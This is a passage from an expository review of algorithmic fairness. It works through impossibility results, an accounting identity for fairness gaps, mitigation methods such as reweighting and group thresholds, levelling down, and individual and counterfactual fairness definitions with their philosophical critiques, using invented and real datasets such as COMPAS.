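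These results depend on the full definitions. Predictive parity is only half of sufficiency, and it can coexist with demographic parity. Suppose the system flags 200 people in A and 200 in B, and 160 of those flagged in each group have the outcome. It then flags 20 percent of each group, and 80 percent of its flags are correct in both. But among the people it does not flag, 42.5 percent have the outcome in A and 5 percent in B.

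An imperfect system can satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds, provided that it never flags anyone wrongly. If it flags 80 percent of the people with the outcome in each group and nobody else, both groups have a false positive rate of zero, a false negative rate of 20 percent and a predictive value of 100 percent. Sufficiency still fails, because about 17 percent of the unflagged people in A have the outcome, compared with 5 percent in B.

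When the outcome has more than two values, a system has another way to satisfy both independence and separation. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition. Suppose a university predicts whether students will drop out, stay enrolled beyond the normal period or graduate. Two groups have the same share of graduates, but one has more dropouts and the other more students who stay on. If the system can identify likely graduates but cannot tell the other two outcomes apart, it can satisfy both definitions and still be useful. This requires the groups to differ only in ways the system does not detect, which Grazioso and colleagues consider exceedingly rare in practice. They also showed that the conflict between separation and sufficiency holds for any number of outcomes, as long as the system is imperfect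 enough that at least one prediction can occur under every outcome.

### The Pokémon theorem

An auditor might respond by choosing compatible criteria and certifying any system that meets them all. Smola and Smola published a theorem in May 2026 that limits what such a certificate can guarantee. If the two groups' data differ in any way, the groups will violate some other criterion even if they satisfy every criterion on a finite checklist.

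Suppose a system's only data is each person's number of earlier convictions, which can be 0, 1 or 2. In the first group, 25 percent of people have no convictions, 50 percent have one and 25 percent have two. In the second, half have none and half have two. In both groups, half the people with each number of convictions have the outcome the system predicts, so the base rates are equal. An auditor who compares the average number of convictions finds 1 in both groups, but a rule that flags everyone with two convictions would flag a quarter of the first group and half of the second.

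In the theorem, a criterion is a function that gives each person a number based on their data, and the groups satisfy it if the average number is the same in both. For demographic parity, the number is 1 for people the system flags and 0 for everyone else. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Represent each group as a point in a space with a very large, often infinite, number of dimensions. Smola and Smola use a standard construction in which two groups share a point only if their data have exactly the same distribution.
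2. Draw an arrow from one group's point to the other's. Each criterion corresponds to a direction in this space, and the groups satisfy it when the arrow is at right angles to that direction.
3. If the groups satisfy the whole checklist, the arrow is at right angles to every direction on it. But the groups differ, so the arrow has some length, and the direction of the arrow itself is a criterion that they violate.

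Unlike the Kleinberg theorem, this argument applies even when groups have equal base rates, because it does not depend on base rates. It also extends to criteria that compare people with the same outcome, such as equal error rates.

When the data can take infinitely many values, one can easily construct groups that differ but all pass a given checklist. A checklist of ten criteria sets ten conditions on a group's makeup, and the group's shares must also add up to 100 percent, which is an eleventh. Sorting people into twelve categories gives twelve shares to adjust, so the mix can change while still meeting all eleven conditions.

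### What a violated criterion proves

The theorem has mathematical limits. If the data can take only a few values, a finite checklist can show whether two groups have the same distribution. In the example with convictions, an auditor could do this by comparing both the average and the share of people with two convictions. A finite checklist is also enough for an audit that uses only flags and outcomes. Each group then has four cells, and the base rate, false positive rate and false negative rate determine the share of people in each cell. If these three rates are the same in both groups, every other criterion based on those cells holds too. The theorem matters most when an auditor wants to rule out differences in a large set of personal data.

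A short checklist can also capture most of the difference between two groups. Smola and Smola tested this on three datasets, using criteria chosen to cover the directions in which people's data vary most. By one measure, 2 such criteria captured all but a tenth of the difference between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. Capturing the same share took 12 criteria for men and women in a dataset on income, and 30 for white and non-white people in Californian census data. However, these criteria are abstract combinations of features, which an auditor would not normally choose.

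Smola and Smola conclude that "Unfairness thus originates in the data, not in the algorithm", but this follows only if every difference between the groups' data counts as unfairness. Suppose a lender's records include height, which its system ignores, and that two groups of applicants differ only in height. The lender approves the same share of each group and makes the same errors about each. The groups still violate the criterion of equal average height, but nobody has been wronged. In an appendix, Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters for a decision depends on the application. Their proof shows that some criterion must fail, but not that this criterion matters morally. A system may therefore be fair even if no finite checklist can certify it as fair. The conflicts between the three families are harder to dismiss, because the violated criterion is always one that people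 have seriously proposed as a requirement of fairness.

Some criteria missing from a typical checklist matter. Suppose that race and sex divide a population into four equal groups, and that a system flags every Black woman and every white man but nobody else. It flags half of each race and half of each sex, so an auditor who checks race and sex separately finds demographic parity, even though the system flags every Black woman. Michael Kearns and his co-authors call this fairness gerrymandering, as Grazioso and colleagues explain. Chouldechova raised a similar problem in 2016, that equal error rates overall can hide unequal ones among defendants with similar criminal records. Auditors can add such subgroups to the checklist, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each new attribute, and many contain too few people for reliable rates, so someone has to decide which ones to check.

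## How large the conflict is and what technical mitigation does to it

The impossibility theorems prove that a score must fail some fairness criterion when base rates differ, but not by how much. A gap of one percentage point and a gap of forty both count as failures. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) derives an equation for the size of the failure. The equation also helps explain what happens when developers adjust a system to close one of the gaps.

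### An equation for the size of the conflict

The equation applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it is not calibrated within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome:

miscalibration + error imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group prevalence

- Miscalibration is the outcome rate in group A minus the rate in group B among people with the same score, weighted and added up over all scores.
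- Error imbalance is the average score in A minus the average score in B among people with the same outcome, weighted and added up over both outcomes.
- Mean squared error is the average of (score − outcome)², which is 0 for a perfect predictor.
- The difference in group prevalence is A's share of the people with the outcome minus A's share of the people without it.

The weight for each score or outcome is the share of the population that has it, times A's share of those people, times B's share. A gap therefore counts most where there are many people and the groups are evenly mixed.

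In the invented example, flagged people in both groups score 0.8, while the others score 0.2 in A and 0.05 in B. The mean squared error is 0.115. Group A supplies 71.4 percent of the people with the outcome and 38.5 percent of those without it, a difference of 0.330. Multiplying the two gives a total of 0.038, which divides up as follows:

| | Gap (A minus B) | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
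| Average score, people without the outcome | 0.2325 | 0.154 | 0.036 |
| Average score, people with the outcome | 0.03 | 0.071 | 0.002 |
| Outcome rate at the same score | 0 | | 0 |

Nearly all of the total is imbalance among people without the outcome, who score much higher in A.

The proof splits up the covariance between outcome and group, a measure of how strongly the two go together. Here it is 0.075.

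1. Among people with the same score, any remaining covariance between outcome and group is miscalibration. Because the score is calibrated overall, the rest equals the covariance between score and group.
2. Among people with the same outcome, any remaining covariance between score and group is error imbalance. The rest arises because people with the outcome score higher and are more often in A. It equals 0.075 times the difference in average score between people with and without the outcome, which is 0.671 − 0.177, or about 0.495.
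3. Miscalibration and imbalance must therefore add up to the other 50.5 percent of 0.075, which is 0.038. For a calibrated score, that percentage is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcome, and this gives the equation.

Suppose the system reported only flags, so that the 1,300 people without a flag all had to get the same score, 0.108, which is their overall outcome rate. Error imbalance would fall from 0.038 to 0.016, but miscalibration would rise from 0 to 0.023, because unflagged people have the outcome more often in A than in B. Their sum would rise slightly, to 0.039, because the scores would be less accurate.

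The same calculation can be done with ProPublica's counts of Black and white defendants. The mean squared error is 0.226, about twice that of the invented system, but the difference in prevalence is only 0.116, so the total is smaller, at 0.026. Error imbalance, which ProPublica complained about, makes up 56 percent of the total. The other 44 percent is miscalibration, mostly among defendants rated low risk. In that group, 35 percent of Black defendants and 29 percent of white defendants were arrested again.

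### Testing the equation

Elzayn and Goldin tested the equation on four datasets: COMPAS, American incomes, German loan applicants and a Portuguese bank's marketing records. They trained four kinds of model on each and gave the models more and more facts about each person. The measured total stayed close to the predicted total throughout, and it fell as the models became more accurate.

They then tried nine fairness methods from Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, two widely used free toolkits. Methods that reduced either miscalibration or imbalance tended to increase the other. These methods also tended to make the model less accurate, which raised the total. They also tested penalising a model for imbalance among people with the outcome. On some datasets this also reduced the imbalance among people without the outcome, but on COMPAS it reversed the direction of that imbalance.

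A more accurate score always has a smaller total, so Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness go together. But as they acknowledge, gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Suppose a new system predicted perfectly for group B and no better than before for A. The total would fall from 0.038 to 0.026. But people without the outcome would now score 0 in B and still average 0.32 in A, so the gap between them would widen from 0.23 to 0.32. The total would fall only because people with the outcome would now score higher in B than in A. Because of the weights, a large gap also adds little to the total if one of the groups is very small.

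When the outcome is an amount, such as income, rather than yes or no, even an imperfect predictor can be calibrated and balanced in both groups. This happens in Elzayn and Goldin's example because the groups differ only in the share of their members in the upper half of the range, and the model identifies which half each person is in but nothing more.

### Three places to intervene

Developers can change the data, the training objective, or the finished model's scores and thresholds.

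One way to change the data is reweighting, which Amsterdam tried in its welfare check. The developer weights each combination of group and outcome so that the groups' base rates become equal. In the invented example, each person with the outcome would count 1.75 times in B and 0.7 times in A. With corresponding weights for everyone else, both base rates become 35 percent. The model then learns from data in which group and outcome are unrelated.

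The developer can change the training objective by adding a penalty for unfairness to the usual penalty for errors. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes a version called adversarial debiasing. A second model is trained to infer each person's group from the first model's predictions, and the first model is penalised whenever the inference is correct. Like reweighting, this requires access to the training process, which an organisation that buys its system from a vendor may not have. Such an organisation can still adjust the scores or thresholds, which is called post-processing.

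Which mitigation helps depends on how the data are biased. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes label bias, where the records give some people the wrong outcome, from selection bias, where some people are more likely to be in the records. Its example of label bias is an American health algorithm that used the cost of care as a proxy for need, although hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Equalising the rates at which the algorithm selects Black and white patients does not reveal which patients were wrongly recorded as healthy. The paper proves that minimising a fairness measure on biased data sometimes fails to give the fairest result, but it also explains why this sometimes works. In earlier simulations, other researchers added bias to fair data and trained models on the result. Some models trained with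 a fairness constraint were more accurate on the original fair data than models trained without one.

### Group thresholds and random decisions

The best-known post-processing method comes from Hardt and colleagues, and Fairlearn includes a version of it. To achieve equalized odds, it works like this:

1. For each group, calculate the false positive and false negative rates at every possible threshold.
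2. Look for a pair of rates that both groups can reach. Each group may need a different threshold.
3. If no thresholds match, randomise. Using one threshold for a random half of a group and another for the rest gives error rates halfway between the two.
4. Among the pairs of rates that both groups can reach, choose the one with the lowest cost.

In the invented example, only the false positive rates differ, at 20 percent in group A and 5 percent in group B. Group A's scores are not good enough to lower its false positive rate without missing more people who should be flagged. One way to equalise the rates is to ignore the scores of a random fifth of group B and flag 80 percent of those people by lottery. This leaves B's false negative rate unchanged and raises its false positive rate to 20 percent. The system then wrongly flags 120 more people in B, and nobody in A is better off.

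The random numbers can also change from one run to the next. Narla ran the same Fairlearn code twice and got different results until the random seed was fixed. Without a fixed seed, an applicant near the threshold could be approved in one run and refused in another.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, studied what is possible if the scores must also stay calibrated within each group. They proved that calibration leaves room for only one condition on errors, such as an equal average score among people with the outcome. Their method meets that condition by withholding information from the group with the smaller error:

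1. Measure the error in each group. In A, people with the outcome score 0.68 on average, which is 0.32 too low. In B they score 0.65, which is 0.35 too low.
2. Find the error if everyone in A simply got A's base rate of 0.5 as a score. It would be 0.50.
3. Give the base rate to a random share of A. The share needed is (0.35 − 0.32) / (0.50 − 0.32), or one sixth.

The error is now 0.35 in both groups, and the scores are still calibrated. But the average score of people in A without the outcome has risen from 0.32 to 0.35, so the gap between them and people in B without the outcome has grown. The total in Elzayn and Goldin's equation has risen from 0.038 to 0.040.

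Equalising the average scores of people without the outcome would be impossible here. Their average is 0.32 in A, and giving everyone in B the group's base rate, the least informative calibrated score, would raise the average in B only to 0.20. For the same reason, Pleiss and colleagues could not use this method to equalise the false positive rates of Black and white defendants in COMPAS. They also proved that no other method can meet both requirements with fewer errors. They found their method unsatisfactory because it makes one group's scores worse and withholds information about people chosen at random.

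### Calibrated scores and equal error rates in the decisions

Calibrated scores can still lead to decisions with equal error rates. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) proved exactly when a single cutoff for everyone can achieve this. In each group, the outcome rate must be at least the cutoff among people who are flagged and below the cutoff among people who are not.

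With the lottery in group B, the decisions pass this test for some cutoffs. Among flagged people, 80 percent in A and 50 percent in B have the outcome. Among the others, 20 percent in A and about 6 percent in B have it. If each person's score is the outcome rate for people in their group with the same flag status, the scores are calibrated, and a cutoff of 0.4 for everyone gives equal error rates. A cutoff of 0.6 would not work, because flagged people in B score only 0.5.

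Reich and Vijaykumar's method first takes the equal error rates that pass the test and finds the ones that minimize the decision-maker's loss. It then looks for calibrated scores that produce those error rates and are as close as possible to the original scores. This usually means randomly moving some people to a different score. On the COMPAS data, with a cutoff of 0.54, the method removed the gap in error rates between Black and white defendants and kept the scores calibrated.

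They also simulated a lender, using an American survey to predict who would keep up with rent, mortgage and utility payments. The lender approved only people with a score above about 0.9. This time the method equalised only the share of creditworthy people who got a loan:

| | More educated | Less educated | Lender's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most accurate score | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
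| Calibrated score with equal shares | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Most accurate score without sensitive data | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

The method helped less educated people partly at the expense of more educated people, but both groups and the lender did better than under the common practice of leaving out sensitive data. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that the conflict between ProPublica's and Northpointe's standards remains.

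### How much small tolerances help

In practice, an auditor might accept a gap of a few percentage points between groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) tested how much this helps by counting the combinations of rates, in whole percentages, that satisfy the criteria for false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values together. They found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations remained when base rates differed by up to about 20 points.

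They then used five real datasets to form 32 pairs of a prediction task and a way of grouping people. In 29 pairs, at least one selection of people met all three criteria within a small margin. Base rates near 50 percent made this easier. For long commutes in New York, the base rates of racial groups differed by 21 points, yet it was possible to select anywhere from 5 to 55 percent of the population and meet the criteria. For a Ukrainian school test in German, the gap between rural and urban pupils was smaller, at 18 points, but the overall base rate was only 11 percent and no selection met the criteria.

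Developers have less reason for optimism than these results suggest. The program that searched for the selections was given everyone's outcome in advance, so the results prove that a fair selection existed, but not that a model could find it. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such a model.

A tolerance in percentage points is also easy to meet when the rates are low. Suppose the system in the invented example flagged only a quarter as many people, with the same predictive value. The false positive rates would be 5 percent in A and 1.25 percent in B, and the other two rates would be equal in both groups. All three criteria would hold within five points, but people without the outcome would still be four times as likely to be flagged in A as in B, and the system would miss 80 percent of the people with the outcome. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) measures disparities as ratios partly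 for this reason.

### Post-processing in eight evaluations

In a paper published in September 2026, Narla tested Fairlearn's post-processing in eight evaluations, each with two or three models. The table covers only the gradient boosting models. It shows the gap in flagging rates between the most and least flagged groups, in percentage points, before and after post-processing meant to equalise those rates. It omits an evaluation that reused the law school data.

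| Evaluation | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS, by race | 86 | 57 |
| COMPAS, groups of at least 30 | 36 | 20 |
| American incomes, by race | 30 | 37 |
| American incomes, groups of at least 30 | 30 | 8 |
| Law school, by race | 35 | 3 |
| Student performance, by sex | 24 | 22 |
| Health survey, by race | 9 | 1 |
| Consumer loans, by income | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Farm loans, by type of business | 0.9 | 3.1 |

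Across all the models, the method reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points, and increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5. Most of the failures with large gaps were due to very small groups. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and a single person can move a group's rate from 0 to 100 percent. When groups of fewer than 30 people were excluded, the method reduced the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. The last failure disappeared when Narla chose the thresholds using data that the model had not been trained on. Five of the 14 cases use the same law school data, so the evidence is weaker than 14 independent cases would provide.

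A smaller gap did not always mean better treatment. Before the adjustment, the consumer loan model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. Afterwards the rates were almost equal, but the model flagged about 40 percent of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4 percent overall. Only 20 percent defaulted. Part of this increase in flagging may have come from a change in how the software set its thresholds, rather than from the fairness requirement. Narla did not run the comparison that would separate the two effects.

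### Levelling down

Levelling down means achieving equality by making one group worse off without helping anyone else. The 120 extra people wrongly flagged by lottery in group B are an example. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* gives a more serious one, in which a system for predicting lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Doctors can find more of these cases by treating Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high risk, though this also leads to more unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, the software can close it by moving white patients whose risk is uncertain from high risk to low. This leaves more cancers undetected among white patients without finding any more among Black patients.

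Software lowers the better-served group's rate because developers usually ask it for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality requirement. Suppose the system finds 90 percent of cancers in white patients and 70 percent in Black patients. To reach 90 percent in both groups, it would have to flag many Black patients whom it confidently rates as low risk, and most of those flags would be wrong. Setting both rates at about 80 percent changes only uncertain cases in each group, so it reduces accuracy less. When the paper tested Fairlearn's own introductory example with three different equality requirements, the software raised one group's rate and lowered the other's every time. Fairness reports often give only the gap between groups, so they don't show whether one group's rate fell. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also found cases where fairness constraints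 made some subgroups significantly worse off.

The levelling-down objection applies when one group's loss narrows the gap between groups but benefits no one. It does not apply when a bank that can make only 100 loans gives more to one group and fewer to another, because the first group gains. Someone who values equality for its own sake could still defend a loss that benefits no one, but few philosophers think that equality is all that matters.

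*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* proposes setting a minimum rate for every group instead. For example, a hospital could require the system to find at least 85 percent of cancers in each group. The rate for White patients would stay at 90 percent, and the rate for Black patients would have to rise from 70 to 85 percent. There would be more unnecessary scans, and a gap of five points would remain.

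### Working towards a chosen target

Once someone has chosen a target, such as a minimum rate or a maximum gap, developers can estimate whether the system can meet it, find the way to meet it with the least loss, and work out who would bear that loss. Reich and Vijaykumar's method, for example, lets the user decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap in error rates, and finds the smallest possible gap when the rates can't be made equal.

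Than proved that a system with equal error in both groups must have at least as much error overall as the best possible system has in the group that is harder to predict. In the invented example, the mean squared error is 0.16 in A and 0.07 in B. If nobody can do better for A, equal error means raising B's to 0.16. Giving everyone in B a score of 0.2, the group's base rate, would produce the same error, so B's scores would be no more accurate than if the system ignored all information about individuals. Than also argues that small datasets and overly simple models cause disparities even when the data are clean, but the bound for small datasets is weak because a system with equal error in both groups could also satisfy it.

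Better information about the group whose outcomes are harder to predict can reduce the gap in error rates without harming anyone. Pleiss and colleagues recommended this for COMPAS, where more data or more informative facts about Black defendants could directly reduce the error rates for that group. This takes longer than changing a threshold, and it may mean collecting more personal data about the people the system already treats worst.

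## Definitions that compare individuals or trace causes

The criteria so far compare group averages. A lender can equalise two groups' approval rates or error rates and still refuse one applicant while approving another just like her. Two other approaches define fairness for individuals. One requires that similar people get similar decisions, and the other requires that a person would have got the same decision if they had belonged to another group.

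### Treating similar people similarly

The best-known version of the first approach comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Researchers call it individual fairness. It needs a similarity measure, which gives any two people x and y a distance d(x, y), here from 0 to 1, for the task at hand. The system gives each person a probability of each possible decision, written M(x), and must satisfy

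D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, D can simply be the difference between the two people's chances of approval. Applicants at a distance of 0.1 may then differ in their chances of a loan by at most ten percentage points.

A single cutoff usually breaks this rule. Two applicants on either side of it may be almost identical, yet one is certain to get the loan and the other has no chance. The chance of approval has to rise gradually, so the lender must decide some cases by lottery. Among the policies that obey the rule, the lender may choose the one that loses the least money.

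Suppose three people apply for a loan. Ana belongs to a group that has faced discrimination, and has a credit score of 60 out of 100. Ben and Carl belong to another group and score 80 and 60. One measure of the distance between two applicants is the difference in their scores divided by 100. Another uses the same formula but adds 20 points to Ana's score beforehand, on the assumption that discrimination lowered it by that much.

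| Pair | Distance by raw score | Distance by adjusted score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana and Ben | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ana and Carl | 0 | 0.2 |
| Ben and Carl | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both measures allow Ben a 90 percent chance of a loan and Carl a 70 percent chance. But the raw measure then requires Ana's chance to be 70 percent, like Carl's, while the adjusted measure requires it to be 90 percent, like Ben's. The lender can satisfy both only by giving all three the same chance, which would make their scores irrelevant. To choose between the measures, someone has to decide how far discrimination lowered Ana's score and whether a lender should make up for it, because the formula doesn't settle either question.

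The choice of measure also determines how much the groups' approval rates can differ. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest gap the rule permits equals the smallest average distance possible when the members of one group are matched to members of the other. If everyone in Ana's group scored 20 points less than a counterpart in Ben's, the raw measure would permit a gap of 20 percentage points, while the adjusted measure would permit none and so guarantee demographic parity.

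Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the measure, or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They acknowledged that justifying the assumption that such a measure would be available was among the hardest parts of their approach. They thought that machine learning might help to build a measure within each group, but that comparisons across groups, such as the one between Ana and Ben, may need human insight.

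### Is there a conflict with group fairness?

Technical work usually treats individual and group fairness as conflicting. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, a survey (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026), describes them as often mathematically incompatible. If two groups' scores differ, equal approval rates may require a different threshold for each group, and then applicants from different groups with nearly the same score can get different decisions.

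Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the real disagreement is about why the groups differ. Each explanation can support a definition of either kind:

| Assumed cause of the disparity | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal choices | Raw similarity measure | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Similarity measure adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

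Carl may object that Ana has a better chance of a loan with the same score. On Binns's account, Carl is disputing the assumption that discrimination lowered her score, and he would have the same objection to a lender that used demographic parity. He also cannot appeal to a right to have his case judged on its own merits. A statistical model gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded facts, so even an individually fair model generalises about people.

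Binns's argument removes a conflict of principle, but equal approval rates may still violate the measure once someone has chosen it. The table also oversimplifies calibration. A doctor might think that unjust structures caused a difference in disease rates and still want calibrated scores, because patients need accurate diagnoses whatever made them ill.

### Fleisher's criticisms

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives four arguments that individual fairness cannot define fairness. One is that similar treatment can still be unfair, as when a lender refuses everyone for no good reason. Dwork and colleagues gave a related example themselves. If nearly everyone in a minority has a low credit score, an advertiser can show low scorers a hostile message instead of a loan offer. Individual fairness permits this, even though it drives away most of the minority and few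 of the majority.

Fleisher also warns that a measure learned from people's judgements may pick up their implicit biases. His third objection is that the definition is circular, because nobody can decide which similarities matter without already having views about what fairness requires, as Ana's case illustrates.

The fourth objection is that some values have no common scale. A scholarship committee might be unable to choose between a gifted applicant and a needy one. Learning that the needy applicant had ten dollars less than the committee thought probably wouldn't settle the choice, although it would if the two were exactly tied. This suggests that the committee was not weighing talent and need on a single scale. A distance between applicants is a single number, so there may be no correct measure for a task like this.

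*Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) points out that treating similar people similarly can also give members of a protected group outcomes they like less, because people can want different things. Two equally qualified nurses may prefer different shifts, but the rule would give them the same chance of each.

Fleisher concludes that individual fairness is one tool among several. This seems right, and it does little to weaken the proposal by Dwork and colleagues, since they always treated the similarity measure as something society has to supply. Once there is a measure, the rule forbids arbitrary differences that group averages can hide. It also makes unfairness easier to demonstrate. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that any breach of an individual notion of fairness should leave finite evidence, which under this rule is two people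 and their chances of approval.

### Counterfactual fairness

Someone who suspects discrimination may not be able to point to a similar person who did better. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) instead compares people with themselves. It defines a decision as fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Anything else about the person that would have been different as a result is also changed in the comparison.

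To work out what would have been different, the developer draws a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, and writes an equation for each effect. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. The diagram therefore has arrows from race and aggressiveness to car colour, and from aggressiveness to accidents.

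To add some numbers, suppose that a driver's liking for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 2 if they belong to that group. For a member of the group whose liking for red is 5, the calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the hidden cause from the known facts. The driver's aggressiveness is 3.
2. Change the driver's race in the diagram and leave aggressiveness at 3.
3. Recalculate the effects. The driver's liking for red would have been 3.

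An insurer that sets prices by how much drivers like red fails the test even though it never uses race, because it would have charged this driver less as a member of another group. An insurer that knows the driver's race can subtract the 2 and get 3 whichever group the driver belongs to. The first insurer would pass the cruder test that Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe, which changes only the group label and leaves every other fact the same.

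Kusner and colleagues tested their method on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. They assumed that race and sex had biased all three measures. One version of the method subtracted the part of each student's scores that could be predicted from race and sex, and used what was left. Its typical error was about 5 percent larger than that of a model that used everything, including race and sex.

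The subtraction compares students with others of the same race and sex, which looks much like demographic parity. Kusner and colleagues proved that their method produces demographic parity in some conditions, chiefly that the recorded facts reveal the hidden causes exactly, as they do for the driver. Researchers dispute how far the resemblance goes. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) is a reply to *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022).

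The approach can also avoid the conflict in the impossibility theorems by changing what the lender predicts. If race affects who defaults, Kusner and colleagues would have the lender predict only the part of the risk that race did not cause. In the model, that part is unrelated to race, so the base rates no longer differ and the criteria no longer conflict. But borrowers of different races will still default at different rates, and the criteria still conflict for those defaults. Kusner and colleagues accept that banks may find this approach unfair.

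Causal definitions depend on the diagram and its equations, which the data cannot fully check. Infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, even experimental ones, so Kusner and colleagues treat part of any such model as conjecture. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge how close they are to the actual one. This closely resembles choosing a similarity measure.

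### Which pathways are legitimate

Group membership can affect a decision in several ways, and some of them may be fair. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, which *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses. The university admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments. It arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants. In the causal diagram, one arrow runs directly from sex to admission, and another path runs through the choice of department.

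Kusner and colleagues consider the path through choice of department acceptable if applicants control that choice. Someone who thinks that schools and families steer women away from mathematics could draw the same diagram and call that path unfair. Path-specific fairness lets the user mark which paths are unfair. It requires that changing a person's group not change the decision along those paths, and it ignores the others.

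In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) simulated a college that enforced such a definition when choosing among 100,000 applicants from two racial groups. One group had fewer educational opportunities and therefore lower average preparation and test scores. Path-specific fairness allowed race to affect admission through preparation, but not through access to test coaching. The college saw only race and test score. The best policy that satisfied path-specific fairness was to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of score or race. The best policy under full counterfactual fairness was the same.

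The short proof assumes that an applicant with any given score might have had any other score if they had belonged to the other group.

1. Take the applicant with the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance across the scores the applicant might have had in the other group.
2. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does. So everyone in the other group has the maximum chance.
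3. Everyone in the first group must also match an average taken over the other group, so they have the maximum chance too.

If the college also recorded age, which race does not affect, it could admit people by age but still not by score. The result does not hold if race shifts everyone's score by the same amount, because the college could then set a separate cutoff for each race, with the cutoffs differing by that amount. Kusner and colleagues' subtraction method for law students assumes such a constant shift. Nilforoshan and colleagues think these cases are rare.

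They also proved a more general result, which covers definitions that compare applicants who would graduate if admitted. For almost every possible population, a policy that satisfies one of these causal definitions is worse than some available alternative according to every decision-maker in a broad class, whose members all value graduation and differ only in how much weight, if any, they give diversity. In the simulation, the alternatives produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group. The class excludes applicants with low scores, who have a chance in a lottery and perhaps none otherwise, and anyone who thinks people have a right to a decision free of racial influence, whatever the consequences. But the result is a serious problem for defenders of causal fairness who hope to help disadvantaged groups, as they usually do.

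### Can race or sex be a separate cause?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the diagrams themselves. A causal diagram assumes modularity, which means that one arrow can be changed without changing the others. Under this assumption, if men and women in the Berkeley diagram were made to apply to the same departments, "sex" would still mean what it does now and have the same direct effect on admission.

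They think this misunderstands what a social group is, and compare it to a diagram in which being Catholic causes people to attend Mass and to believe in papal infallibility. If all Catholics gave up Mass and went to synagogue on Saturdays, Catholicism would have become a different religion, rather than the same religion with one less effect, because Mass is part of what makes it Catholicism. In the same way, the pattern of men choosing mathematics and women choosing other subjects is part of what sex means as a social status.

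This matters for fairness because, in their view, social meaning makes discrimination a distinctive wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but this is not the same wrong as rejecting women, because earlobes do not affect anyone's standing in society. Imagining away the social patterns to isolate the effect of "sex on its own" leaves something more like the earlobe case. Knowing how Berkeley would treat women if they applied to mathematics as often as men may therefore reveal little about whether it actually discriminates.

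Kusner and colleagues had already defended treating race and sex as causes. They regard a change of race in a diagram as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, researchers can change the race an employer perceives by randomising the names on job applications. Nilforoshan and colleagues also suggest that studying perceived race can sometimes avoid the difficulty.

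Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one could tell a decision-maker that a candidate is a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility and observe the result. They deny that this isolates the effect of Catholicism, and say that most interpretations of experiments with job applications wrongly claim to isolate an effect in the same way. But an employer who calls back fewer applicants when only the names change is treating people differently because of the race the names suggest, and researchers can establish this without settling what race is. Counterfactual fairness requires knowing much more, such as the test score an applicant would have had after growing up as a member of another race. Changing the name on an application cannot reveal that score, and the objection is strongest against counterfactual claims of this kind.

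## Which statistic, if any, does fairness require?

Individual and causal definitions depend on a similarity measure or a causal diagram that someone has to supply. Group statistics can be calculated from counts alone, but when base rates differ, an imperfect system cannot equalise all of them across groups. If fairness required all of them to be equal, no such system could be fair. Philosophers have therefore asked whether fairness requires any of them.

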